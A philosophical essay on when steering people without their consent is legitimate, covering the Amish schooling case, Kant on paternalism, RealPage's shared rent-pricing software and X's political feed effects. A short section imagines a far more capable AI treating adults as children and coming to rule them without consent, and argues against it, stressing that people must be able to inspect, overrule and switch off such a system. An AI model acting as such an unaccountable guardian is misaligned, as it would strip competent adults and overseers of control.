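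According to Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg accepted the court's decision for the reasons given by Justice Byron White. White thought that two years of schooling made a fairly small difference to the children and might matter greatly to the survival of the Amish, but he would have seen a very different case if the parents had refused all schooling. One would expect Feinberg to side with Douglas, because he also complained that an education for only one way of life closes off the others, so that a pious Amish farmer will find it hard to become an engineer or a doctor. Bandman finds Feinberg's position inconsistent, since a child who misses the ninth and tenth grades may never go back for the eleventh and twelfth, and without those she can't normally go to college.

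A more serious problem is that no upbringing leaves every future open. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. If a father doesn't have his daughter baptised, she can never join. A mother who moves for a better job may put her son in a school without music lessons. Neither parent seems to have violated the child's rights. If the experts who testified for the fathers were right, high school would make it easier for an Amish child to become a doctor but harder for her to become a contented Amish farmer. We can't settle which loss matters more by counting options.

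A more modest version of a child's right to an open future would require only a reasonable range of options. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) finds this plausible but thinks that nothing in Feinberg's argument explains which options belong in the range. We would have to work that out from children's interests, and the right itself would then add nothing. Millum concludes that no convincing argument supports a distinct right of this kind.

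That seems correct, but parents still shouldn't leave a child unable to reconsider the life they chose for her. Millum himself says that parents may pass on their values but wrong a child if they brainwash her until she can't think for herself. The Amish probably pass this test. Douglas cited one Pennsylvania church in which 30 per cent left, and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. Leaving therefore seems to have been possible, but the figures also weaken Burger's claim that the state's worry about leavers was speculative, since many young people apparently did have to start again outside the community with only eight years of schooling.

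### Are adults children to a more capable AI?

Suppose an AI system surpasses every adult at judging which job, medical treatment or investment will turn out well, by as much as adults surpass five-year-olds. Its owners might then claim that it has a parent's right to steer adults for their own good. Francis Schrag observed in *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977) that even fierce opponents of paternalism, such as John Stuart Mill and Isaiah Berlin, accept it for children without examining why children should be treated differently from adults. If the only reason is that adults are more intelligent, the same reasoning would justify a sufficiently intelligent AI in treating adults as children.

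However, Locke's condition for freedom is a threshold. Someone who can understand the rules she lives under and act within them is free, and *Of Paternal Power* explicitly denies that gratitude or respect for a wiser person gives that person a right to make laws for her. A five-year-old can't yet understand what she would be refusing, but Emily, the 25-year-old in the pension scheme, can weigh her rent against her retirement, and she can still do so when someone else plans better.

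A sceptic can reply that adults set the threshold at their own level of ability, and that a much more capable being would set it higher. This objection is hard to dismiss completely. The exact age is a convention, but the threshold is supposed to mark whether people can run their own lives, and that doesn't depend on how clever anyone else is. It may depend on how complicated the world is, though. If AI systems wrote contracts and ran markets that no human could follow, adults might fall below the threshold for some decisions. But they would then be less like a child than like a client who can't follow her own lawsuit but still hires the lawyer, says what she wants and can dismiss the lawyer.

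Parental power also ends as the child grows up, and Locke compares it to swaddling clothes that gradually loosen. The gap between adults and an improving AI would probably widen instead, so a right to rule based on that gap would never expire. Locke does allow lifelong guardianship for people who never gain the use of reason, but not for ordinary adults. He also describes how temporary power can become permanent without anybody deciding that it should. In early families, grown children kept taking their quarrels to their father out of habit, and he became their king "by an insensible change". Locke treats this as tacit consent, but it doesn't meet Simmons's conditions, because nobody asked the children or gave them a time to object. People who get used to letting an AI settle their disputes could likewise end up ruled by it without having consented.

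Locke worried little about cruel parents because he thought God had made parents so tender that they were more likely to be too lenient. Modern states trust parents less, and courts can punish or overrule them. An AI might behave as kindly as any parent, but a developer would have trained it to do so and could change that. Accountability is a bigger problem. Parents answer to other adults of similar ability, but nobody could hold a far more capable AI guardian to account in the same way unless people kept the power to inspect it, overrule it and switch it off. If people could use that power well, they would no longer be much like children.

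The analogy is strongest when the aim is to make someone independent. Locke thought that governing a child prepares him to govern himself, and good parents try to become unnecessary. The Amish fit this only partly, since they prepared their children to be independent of the outside world more than of the community, but each young person still chose whether to be baptized. An AI that taught Emily to judge investments and then stepped back would be acting like a good parent. An AI that made every decision for her would leave her with less practice each year, and a company that charged for the service would have little reason to change it.

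The family therefore shows that steering people without their consent can be legitimate, but only while they can't yet decide for themselves, and only if the guardian is subject to outside checks and aims to make its role unnecessary. A permanent guardian of competent adults would not meet these conditions, even if it made excellent decisions.

### Kind rule over adults

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant describes a government that treats its subjects as a father treats children who can't tell what is good for them. They have to wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy, and depend on his kindness to want it. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler is benevolent. People disagree about what happiness is, so he thinks the law should leave each of them free to pursue it in their own way, as long as they leave others the same freedom.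 He also says that people can be equal before the law while differing enormously in mental ability, so he would not have accepted an AI's superior intelligence as a reason to give it authority over them.

Kant's ruler imposes one idea of happiness on everybody. A defender of AI guardianship could reply that an AI, unlike an eighteenth-century king, might learn what each person wants and steer each of them towards it. This would answer Kant's complaint about disagreement, but not his complaint that the subjects are passive and have no rights against the ruler. If the AI misread what Emily wanted, or stopped caring about it, she would have no way to insist on it.

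Kant applied his principle narrowly. He denied the vote to women, servants and labourers because he thought they were not their own masters, though he admitted that it was hard to say what being one's own master required. People with power have often found reasons to class other adults as dependents, and the owners of an AI guardian would be tempted to do the same.

Kant was more tolerant of kings than his remark about despotism suggests. Robert S. Taylor argues that Kant supported enlightened absolute monarchy throughout his career, but as a stage on the way to democratic self-government that the monarch himself would begin. An AI guardian that aimed to bring about self-government would be more like a parent than a permanent guardian would be. But somebody would have to decide when the adults were ready, and if the guardian decided, it could always conclude that they weren't. Parents don't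 have this power, because the law sets the age at which their children become adults.

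## The market: rents set with shared pricing software

A market can steer adults without anyone claiming to know what is good for them. Suppose a hospital opens in a mid-sized American city and hires 2,000 people. Nearby landlords each notice that flats are letting quickly and ask for a little more rent. Because of the higher rents, a student looks for a flatmate, a retired couple moves to a smaller town, and a builder turns a car park into apartments. No landlord was trying to bring about any of these changes.

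### Prices without a planner

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known defence of this kind of steering. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people, and that prices let people act on facts they don't know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. A city official allocating flats near the hospital would have to find out who could share and who would happily leave, and many tenants don't know this themselves until the rent goes up.

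Hayek's other argument is about freedom. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he says one person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so that she has to serve his ends instead of following her own plan. Nobody raised rents to make the student take a flatmate, so on this definition nobody coerced her. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he had warned that people who refuse to submit to the impersonal forces of the market will end up submitting to the arbitrary power of other people.

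The student might answer that she can't afford her flat either way. That is true, but Hayek's argument is about whether anyone has power over her, not whether she can pay the rent. People do usually mind a loss more when somebody arranged it.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain thought this judged markets too leniently. *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), which Arthur Ripstein and Nicholas Vrousalis edited after his death, argues that markets govern people, as states do, and need a similar justification even though their authority is impersonal. Hussain compares the invisible hand to a mechanism that drops each person into a maze. The hospital's nurses each choose a flat they can afford, and they all end up living an hour's drive from the hospital, but nobody asked them whether this was a sensible way to arrange a city. He judges such a mechanism by its "reason-sensitivity, transparency,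 and trustworthiness". Roughly, it should draw people into patterns they have good reason to take part in, and they should be able to understand and trust it.

Hussain also says that prices steer people in a way that bypasses their judgement. This seems overstated for rents, since a tenant whose landlord wants another $150 a month may think about little else for weeks. Louis-Philippe Hodgson thinks Hussain's case would be stronger if it focused on the particular powers a market economy creates and the need to justify them. A landlord can raise the rent and evict a tenant who doesn't pay because legislators wrote property law to allow it. Legislators are therefore answerable for the market as a whole, even if nobody is responsible for this month's rents.

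Hayek could accept this much, since he wanted legislators to make general rules and then leave the results alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 is one such rule in the United States, and it forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. Congress's claim to make such rules rests on voters' equal say. It lets landlords set their own rents as long as they do so separately.

### Two landlords

An invented example shows how much that condition can matter. Two landlords own similar buildings. If one charges a rent of p and the other charges r, the first lets this many flats:

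q = 100 − 2p + r

When a landlord raises the rent by 1, two tenants leave. One moves to the rival's building and the other rents from neither landlord, perhaps moving in with parents. Neither landlord has any costs, so each one's profit is the rent times the number of flats let, p(100 − 2p + r), where p is the landlord's own rent and r is the rival's.

If they compete, each landlord takes the other's rent, r, as given and chooses its own rent, p. Its income is 100p − 2p² + rp, which changes with p at the rate 100 − 4p + r. Income is highest where that rate is zero, at p = (100 + r)/4. Both landlords are in the same position, so they charge the same rent. Setting r = p gives 4p = 100 + p, so p is 33.3. Each lets 100 − 33.3 = 66.7 flats and takes in about 2,222.

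Now suppose one person sets both rents at the same level, p. Each building then lets 100 − 2p + p = 100 − p flats and earns p(100 − p). Earnings change with rent at the rate 100 − 2p, which is zero at p = 50, so a rent of 50 earns the most. Each landlord lets 50 flats and earns 2,500. Rents are 50% higher than before, and there are a quarter fewer tenants.

The results differ because a competing landlord ignores the rent a tenant pays after moving next door. Someone setting both rents counts that money too, so they have less reason to keep rents down.

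Without a common decision-maker, rents of 50 would be hard to sustain. If one landlord charges 50, the other does best by charging (100 + 50)/4 = 37.5, which fills 75 flats and brings in about 2,812. The landlord who stayed at 50 fills only 37.5 flats and earns 1,875. Each is tempted to undercut the other. To keep rents at 50, landlords need to know what their rivals actually charge and have a way to stop one another from cutting rents.

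### What RealPage's software did

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The fullest public description of how the software worked is the government's complaint, published in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint's claims are allegations, but it quotes many of the company's own documents.

Landlords using two of RealPage's products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, supplied data on each lease every night, including the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people had visited or applied. Unlike advertised rents, these figures were not public. Landlords used the two products in buildings with about 3 million apartments. RealPage had data on more than 16 million, because customers of its other software had also agreed to share theirs. Its staff also phoned landlords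 about 50,000 times a month to ask about rents and vacancies.

To price a building's two-bedroom flats, AI Revenue Management first selected similar buildings nearby and found the lowest and highest rents for comparable flats there. It then forecast how many of the building's flats would fall vacant and how many people would apply. Finally, it estimated how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent, and recommended a rent. If rents in those nearby buildings rose, it recommended a rise even when the building was letting as planned. It could recommend a rent above their maximum but not below their minimum.

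Such a floor can keep the two landlords' rents at 50. Either landlord could gain by cutting to 37.5 while the other stays at 50, but software that never goes below the lowest competing rent won't recommend the cut.

A building's manager reviewed the recommendations by 9.30 each morning. She could accept them all at once, but she had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each. If RealPage's pricing adviser disagreed with her, the adviser took the matter to her boss. The software could also accept recommendations automatically, by default up to a change of 3 per cent a day or 8 per cent a week. RealPage trained its advisers to get reluctant landlords to switch this setting on with the limits at zero, so that the advisers would only have to persuade them to widen the limits later. Britain's pension rules also rely on a default, but they forbid employers to press their staff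 about opting out.

### The charge and the defence

In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage. They alleged that landlords were unlawfully sharing information and aligning rents through its software, and that RealPage had unlawfully kept a monopoly in such software, with about 80 per cent of the market. The plaintiffs added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. A RealPage executive had said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that held the industry down. The department's announcement also quoted a landlord who called the use of rivals' data "classic price fixing", though the amended complaint shows this remark was about a different RealPage product.

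Two months before the government sued, RealPage (2024) responded to press reports and earlier lawsuits by saying that landlords decide their own rents, can reject any recommendation and are never punished for doing so. It blamed high rents mainly on a housing shortage. It said the software recommends cuts as well as rises and never tells landlords to keep flats empty, and that buildings using it have fewer vacancies than the national average. When the company settled in 2025, its lawyer said in RealPage's announcement that pooling data had lowered rents, because tenants typically sign for less than the advertised rent.

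Some of this is persuasive. A housing shortage would keep rents high with or without RealPage, and between 2017 and 2023 landlords set new rents within 1 per cent of the recommendation only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. The Justice Department points out that more than 85 per cent of final rents were within 5 per cent of the recommendation, but rents seldom move by 5 per cent in a day, so a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have been within that range too.

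In the two-landlord example, coordination leaves buildings emptier, so the vacancy figures are relevant. But they don't show how full the same buildings would have been without the software, and large, professionally run buildings may be easier to fill anyway.

RealPage could also argue, following Hayek, that its software pools scattered knowledge, and does so faster than a landlord reading rival listings. But Hayek's prices inform both sides of the market. RealPage showed landlords what their rivals' tenants were actually paying, and gave tenants nothing comparable to bargain with. Accuracy also doesn't explain why the software had a firm floor and a flexible ceiling for rents.

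Estimates of the harm are much smaller than the 50 per cent rise in the invented example. A rise that large would require every nearby landlord to follow a joint plan exactly, which plainly didn't happen. ProPublica reported a White House analysis that put the cost at $70 a month for each affected flat, or 4 per cent of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. RealPage called the analysis "riddled with flawed assumptions". A settlement between renters and landlords uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the market. These estimates are easy to dispute because they depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition.

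### The settlement, and the cases still open

The *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement that the Justice Department and RealPage announced in November 2025. RealPage's software may no longer use rivals' private data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on that data if it is at least a year old and doesn't come from current leases. If rents can exceed the ceiling by some percentage, they must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage, which the landlord must choose. Landlords must also set their own limits for automatically accepting recommendations, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting.

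A federal judge approved the settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, but it must pay for a monitor to check its compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

The litigation continued. *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the same court refused to dismiss the states' claims, and *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (Oregon Attorney General, 2026) lists nine states that are still suing. In October 2026 another federal court approved a separate settlement in which 41 landlords will pay renters $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes that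 case as settled, but *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* (IBTimes UK) notes that the renters' claims against RealPage itself continue. None of these cases has produced a verdict on whether RealPage broke the law.

### Putting a will back into the market

Hayek's defence covers rents that emerge from many separate decisions, not rents that landlords have handed over to one company. If a tenant's rent goes up because her landlord's software has a floor that prevents it from undercutting the neighbours, she is no longer dealing only with impersonal forces, because somebody at RealPage chose to include that floor. Landlords who used RealPage's advisers also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy. People tolerate a great deal from markets because nobody is in charge of them, but shared software can put somebody partly in charge without anyone having authorised it.

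Many landlords overrode the software's recommendations, so they gave up only part of their control over rents. Koenig (2026) reported in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that a judge let New Jersey pursue most of the landlords it had sued because the state alleged that all but one had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage.

Landlords can coordinate rents without AI. If the managers had agreed on rents over lunch once a month, most people would call it a cartel. According to the Justice Department, landlords did talk to one another directly, and speakers at an industry event in 2020 suggested cocktail hours where competitors could share information. With software, landlords can coordinate without meeting, and rents can change every night across a whole country. A manager can also say truthfully that she only accepted a recommendation. The complaint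 calls RealPage an "algorithmic intermediary", which is also Lazar's term for social media platforms. Unlike users of those platforms, who know they are using them, tenants usually have no idea where the figure for their rent came from.

The case is less clear when landlords share neither data nor a software supplier. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers whose pricing algorithms learned separately, by trial and error. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being programmed to do so. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, which made undercutting unprofitable. A simulation is much simpler than a housing market, but this one exposes a gap in Hayek's argument. Tenants could end up paying cartel-level rents that nobody had willed, and it would be odd to tell them they had nothing to complain about.

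Hussain's view works better for such a case, because he thinks the pattern needs justifying whether or not anyone intended it. It also suggests that being impersonal was never enough to make a market acceptable, and that competition also had to limit what each seller could demand. The settlement deals with RealPage's use of rivals' current data, but would do little about algorithms that learned on their own to avoid competing. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* quoted a critic who thought the settlement gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". This criticism is too harsh given the ban on using rivals' current data, but many landlords can still use the same models.

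### "You can always leave"

In *Private Government* (2017), a book about employers, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues against the idea, often put forward by defenders of markets, that private power is harmless because people can walk away from it. She defines government as any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when those under it have no say in how it works and their rulers needn't answer to them. By this test most American workplaces are private governments. Apple made shop staff queue, unpaid, for bag searches, and Tyson kept poultry workers from going to the toilet. In most of the United States an employer can fire people for what they say about politics in their own time.

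Anderson answers the objection that workers can quit by pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Most people who leave one employer also have to find another with much the same powers. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that firms have to treat people decently to attract staff, and that some restrictions on workers protect their colleagues. He has a point about workers like an engineer with several job offers, who has little to fear from a bad manager. But the threat of leaving only limits how badly an employer can behave. It doesn't give the engineer a say in the rules, and it gives very little protection to a poultry worker in a town with one plant.

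Anderson's main argument applies only loosely to RealPage, because landlords give tenants few orders and a higher rent isn't an order. Her doubts about leaving apply much better. Hayek himself thought that a seller could coerce people who had nowhere else to go, and gave the example of someone who owns the only spring in an oasis. A city has more than one landlord, but it may not have many. The Justice Department counted 595 zip codes that each have at least 1,000 flats in apartment buildings and where five or fewer landlords manage more than half of those flats. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

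Moving costs money, and it helps only if the next landlord sets rents independently. In the two-landlord example, a tenant who leaves one building to escape a rent of 50 finds the same rent in the other. Tenants who give up on both buildings keep rents from going higher, but the person setting the rents has already taken their loss into account. RealPage's software made a similar calculation when it estimated how many tenants a landlord would lose at each rent.

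A tenant can't dismiss RealPage either, because her landlord is the customer. She can complain to her state's attorney general, whom voters elect in most states, or join other renters in suing. Renters who claim from the landlords' $359.9 million settlement will share what is left after legal fees and other costs, with a guaranteed first payment of $10.

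## The platform: X's feed and users' political opinions

People may never notice that what an app shows them has shifted their political opinions a little, and the company that runs the app may not notice either. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, offers its users two feeds. "Following" shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. "For you", the default, uses an algorithm that ranks posts by how likely the user is to respond to them, hides some and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. In May 2022, shortly before he bought the company, Elon Musk warned users that the algorithm was manipulating them without their realising it, according to El Español's *El algoritmo de X, la red social de Elon Musk, a examen* (2026). The best evidence supporting his warning comes from an experiment in 2023, when he controlled the algorithm.

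### Seven weeks on a different feed

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and then answer a second survey. 4,965 people finished, and about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed. X took no part in the research.

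This design allowed two comparisons between people who switched feeds and people who did not. About half of the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed turned the algorithm on, and about half of the roughly 3,760 who began on the algorithmic feed turned it off.

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. On a measure of how much people prioritised issues that Republicans favour, such as inflation, immigration and crime, the average was 42.5 per cent among those who turned the algorithm on and 37.8 per cent among those who didn't. Those who turned it on were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

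The effects are modest and the estimates are rough. The true value behind the 4.7-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7. Turning the algorithm on raised a combined index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm didn't change which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives. Democrats' views hardly moved, so the shift toward conservative positions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

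### Why turning it off did little

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts made up 32 per cent and 33 per cent, so people saw many more liberal posts than conservative ones in both feeds. The feeds differed more in who had written the posts. News organisations wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 21.5 per cent and 27.3 per cent.

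Some people then began following the activists the algorithm had shown them. By the end, 11.7 per cent of those who turned it on followed at least one conservative account, against 8 per cent of those who didn't. As a result, even the chronological feeds of people who had turned it on contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm doesn't unfollow anyone, which would explain why it changed so little.

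That explanation is plausible but not proven, because nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. The people who turned it off were a different group from those who turned it on, and most of them had probably been using it for some time. People who choose a chronological feed are older and better educated on average, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that they may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as wanting more control over what they read. These users might simply react more strongly to the algorithm.

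The result helps explain why an earlier experiment found no political effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concluded from this and related studies that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". But the Meta experiment only turned the algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either, so the two experiments are consistent. Nobody has tested whether Facebook's algorithm changed people's opinions when they first used it.

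The 2023 figures also don't describe X today. Tech Policy Press' *What are the politics of a platform?* reports that Democrats once outnumbered Republicans on the platform by about 20 percentage points and that the two are now nearly level. In October 2026 Musk announced that the algorithm would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) describes a newer study of 715 American users, which found that the algorithm promotes anger-provoking posts, especially to Democrats. An algorithm on another platform, or in another year, might push opinions to the left or in no particular direction.

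It is also unclear whether anyone at X wanted this result. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that it was probably a by-product. The algorithm promotes whatever holds people's attention, and in 2023 that happened to be more conservative content. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

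An owner could still tilt the ranking on purpose. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes research on prominent accounts during the 2024 election. After Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent, far more than for the other accounts. An assassination attempt on Trump the same day may explain part of the rise, but outsiders can't tell how much.

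### Power inside the conversation

Lazar distinguishes two kinds of power over how people deal with one another. Extrinsic power sets limits on a relationship from outside. Defamation law works this way, since two neighbours can say what they like to each other and face the consequences later. Intermediary power works from inside the relationship. If a woman criticises her mayor on X, the software determines which of her followers see the post, when they see it and what appears beside it.

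Intermediaries are much older than software. Lazar's example is Iago, who destroys Othello by manipulating what Othello believes about his wife. Lazar thinks algorithms are unusual because they can be as adaptable as Iago and as pervasive as a language. Iago could tailor his lies to his victim but could only deceive a few people at once, while a language shapes what millions of people can say to one another but nobody can change it quickly. When Mark Zuckerberg decided that Facebook should spread fewer polarising posts, his engineers could change what billions of people saw. One advantage of this power over older kinds of social pressure is that there is somebody to blame and somebody who can fix it.

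The feed also gives X pre-emptive power over its users' options. X rarely removes a news report, but ranking it low enough has nearly the same effect. According to figures in *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016), the average Facebook user in 2015 had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300, so hardly anyone would have scrolled to a post ranked 900th.

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, coined the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to the person it is meant to influence. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both leave drivers free to do something else, but a speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. If a driver ignores Google Maps, it works out a new route from her position and the traffic, and it uses data about her journey to guide other people. By this comparison, the British pension default is like a speed hump because it treats everyone on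 the same terms and changes only when Parliament changes it, whereas the "For you" feed can change after every post a user reads or skips.

Yeung's hypernudges steer people in a direction the designer prefers. The feed clearly fits her description as a way to keep people on X, and it worked, since users who turned the algorithm on were less likely to cut down their use. It fits less well as a way to change users' minds about Ukraine, because the experiment can't show that anyone at X preferred one opinion to another.

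### A city where nobody can disobey

Lazar illustrates the extreme of pre-emptive power with an imaginary city called Pre-Emptopolis. Its residents spend most of their time in a virtual world run by a single set of algorithms. A man who loses his temper can't hit anyone, because the software won't carry out the movement. Nobody can steal, and a message that breaks the designers' rules never arrives. Because the software prevents these acts, the city has no fines or prisons.

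Theories of political authority mostly deal with commands and threats. John Rawls asked when a state may coerce its citizens, and A. John Simmons held that a government with the right to rule is one that its citizens have a duty to obey. In Pre-Emptopolis nobody makes threats, and residents can't disobey, so a duty to obey would be pointless. Any resident could still reasonably ask what gives the designers the right to decide what she may say, especially if they work for a private company, so authority can't be only about coercion and obedience. Lazar concludes that the basic issue is the right to govern, meaning the right to settle a community's norms and put them into effect by whatever method. He thinks people have a duty not to resist or interfere with a rightful governor, and that obedience matters only where the governor uses laws.

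A defender of the older theories could reply that the software is a kind of force, like a locked door, and that political philosophers have always had to justify force. This is partly right, although a prisoner can see a locked door, while residents may not see how the software restricts them. Lazar's replacement also has a problem. If the city's software were perfect, residents couldn't resist, so a duty not to resist would be as pointless as a duty to obey. The duty would matter only to people who could still act from outside, for example by suing the company or switching off its servers. The city example does undermine a common defence of platforms, that they force nobody to do anything. This may well be true of X, but it doesn't establish that X has a right to rank the news.

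Pre-Emptopolis also discusses publicity and the possibility of resistance, which Lazar calls "accidental virtues" of law because governments have long provided them without always meaning to. Lawmakers have to publish a law, so anyone who thinks it unjust can break it in public and invite others to join in. Software works just as well without these virtues, so somebody has to add them deliberately. When X shows fewer people a kind of post, users have no rule to break in protest.

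In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Renée Jørgensen (2023) argues that Lazar should start with the people under power and ask what options they need to avoid oppression, rather than start with whoever holds the power and ask what gives them the right to it. She thinks this makes it easier to notice harms that no particular person inflicts, and to see that law, too, has always removed options quietly. Under the old doctrine of coverture, American wives couldn't own property in their own names. There was no penalty for trying, because the law treated a wife as part of her husband's legal person.

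Jørgensen thinks the kind of option matters more than whether law or software controls it. Some options, such as getting married or scoring a touchdown, exist only because a social practice defines them, so whoever controls the practice can withhold them completely. Others, such as speaking, have so many uses that blocking only some of those uses is hard. When the Chinese authorities suppressed criticism, for example, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters got past online filters by repeatedly posting the characters for "good" and "yes".

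On X, posting a complaint is an option of her second kind, and people will find ways to do it. Being recommended to a million strangers is an option of the first kind, because it exists only within X's ranking system. Writers can try to guess what the algorithm rewards, but X can change that at any time. Jørgensen's starting point also suits the experiment better than Lazar's, since users may have grounds for complaint even if nobody meant to change their opinions. But Lazar's question about who has the right still matters, because one owner can change the ranking whenever he likes.

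### Did users agree to this?

X's obvious defence is that its users consented. They accepted the terms of service, nobody makes them open the app, and they can switch to the other feed with one tap. But consent has to be informed and voluntary to count, and X has a much stronger case that its users' consent was voluntary than that it was informed.

People rarely know what they are accepting. Yeung cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every service one uses would take 244 hours a year. Even someone who read them all could not have learned in 2023 that the "For you" feed might make them think less of Zelensky. The researchers needed thousands of people and random assignment to discover the effect, and X may not have known about it. The company had published source code a few months earlier, but people can't tell from code how readers' opinions will change.

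Yeung describes a similar case at Facebook. The company altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in other people's posts affected what they posted themselves. After a public outcry, it said that they had all consented by accepting its terms. Yeung replies that the users couldn't reasonably have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook had probably not thought of it when it wrote the terms. Gauthier and colleagues obtained informed consent and a university ethics committee's approval before asking people in their study of X to choose a setting that any user could choose, but X can change the feed for everyone without either.

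A clearer notice might help. Yeung imagines a platform that secretly favours certain candidates and drafts two notices for it. In the first, the company says that the ranking is meant to foster its commercial success, which is too vague to warn anybody. In the second, it says that the ranking is meant to make users favour its preferred candidates. Someone who read the second notice and kept using the platform might have waived her right not to be deceived, though Yeung doubts that many people would read it. X could now write an honest notice about the 2023 results, and those who read it would at least know roughly what they were agreeing to.

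Users' agreement with X is also fairly voluntary. People can do without the platform, and only about 21 per cent of American adults use it. King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* reports that liberals were much more likely than others to leave after Musk took over, and describes this as a real limit on an owner's power to persuade. Leaving is harder for a reporter whose sources are all on X, and the 76 per cent of participants who began on the default feed had not necessarily chosen it.

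Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can legitimise automated systems when little is at stake and people could reasonably do without them. By that standard, an adult who reads a clear notice and stays on the "For you" feed has probably agreed to its influence on her own opinions.

### What one user can't agree to for another

Political opinions also affect other people. Suppose a state has a million voters, and 200,000 of them use an algorithmic feed. The feed leads one in a hundred of those users to vote for candidate A instead of candidate B. That is 2,000 people, and because each of them takes a vote from B and gives it to A, the gap between the candidates changes by 4,000. If B would otherwise have won by 3,000, A becomes governor. (The experiment on X didn't measure votes and found no change in party loyalty, so this is only an illustration of how much a small effect could matter.)

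Even if all 200,000 users read an honest notice and agreed to it, they could consent only to the company influencing them. They had no right to let it influence who governs the other 800,000 people. Those people can't opt out by deleting an account, and some of what circulates on X will reach them anyway. The philosopher Belén Laspra told Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and politicians carry content from X into newspapers and parliamentary debates.

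However, this argument also seems to rule out ordinary persuasion. A woman who talks her brother into voting for A affects everyone in the state, and so does a preacher or a volunteer with leaflets. Nobody thinks they need the whole electorate's permission. If they needed it, election campaigns would be impossible.

The objection is correct, and it means that the non-users' complaint can't just be that they never consented. They have a better complaint about equality, which is the basis for holding that an election binds the people who lose it. The sister and the volunteer each have one voice among many, and supporters of B can answer them. Whoever controls a feed can influence what tens of millions of people hear, and B's supporters can't answer a ranking they can't see. More consent from users would not reduce this inequality, which is why Stone and Mittelstadt turn from consent to democratic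 authorisation.

### A ministry and a newspaper editor

Democratic authorisation is hard to apply to the news, though. Suppose an elected government's information ministry secretly ran the same algorithm on the same number of people, with the same effects on their opinions. The ministry would have a better claim to authorisation than X, because voters chose the government, but most people would still find this far more alarming. An election gives a government authority only if voters can judge the government without it managing what they hear, and a ministry that ranked news about its own ministers would be influencing that judgment.

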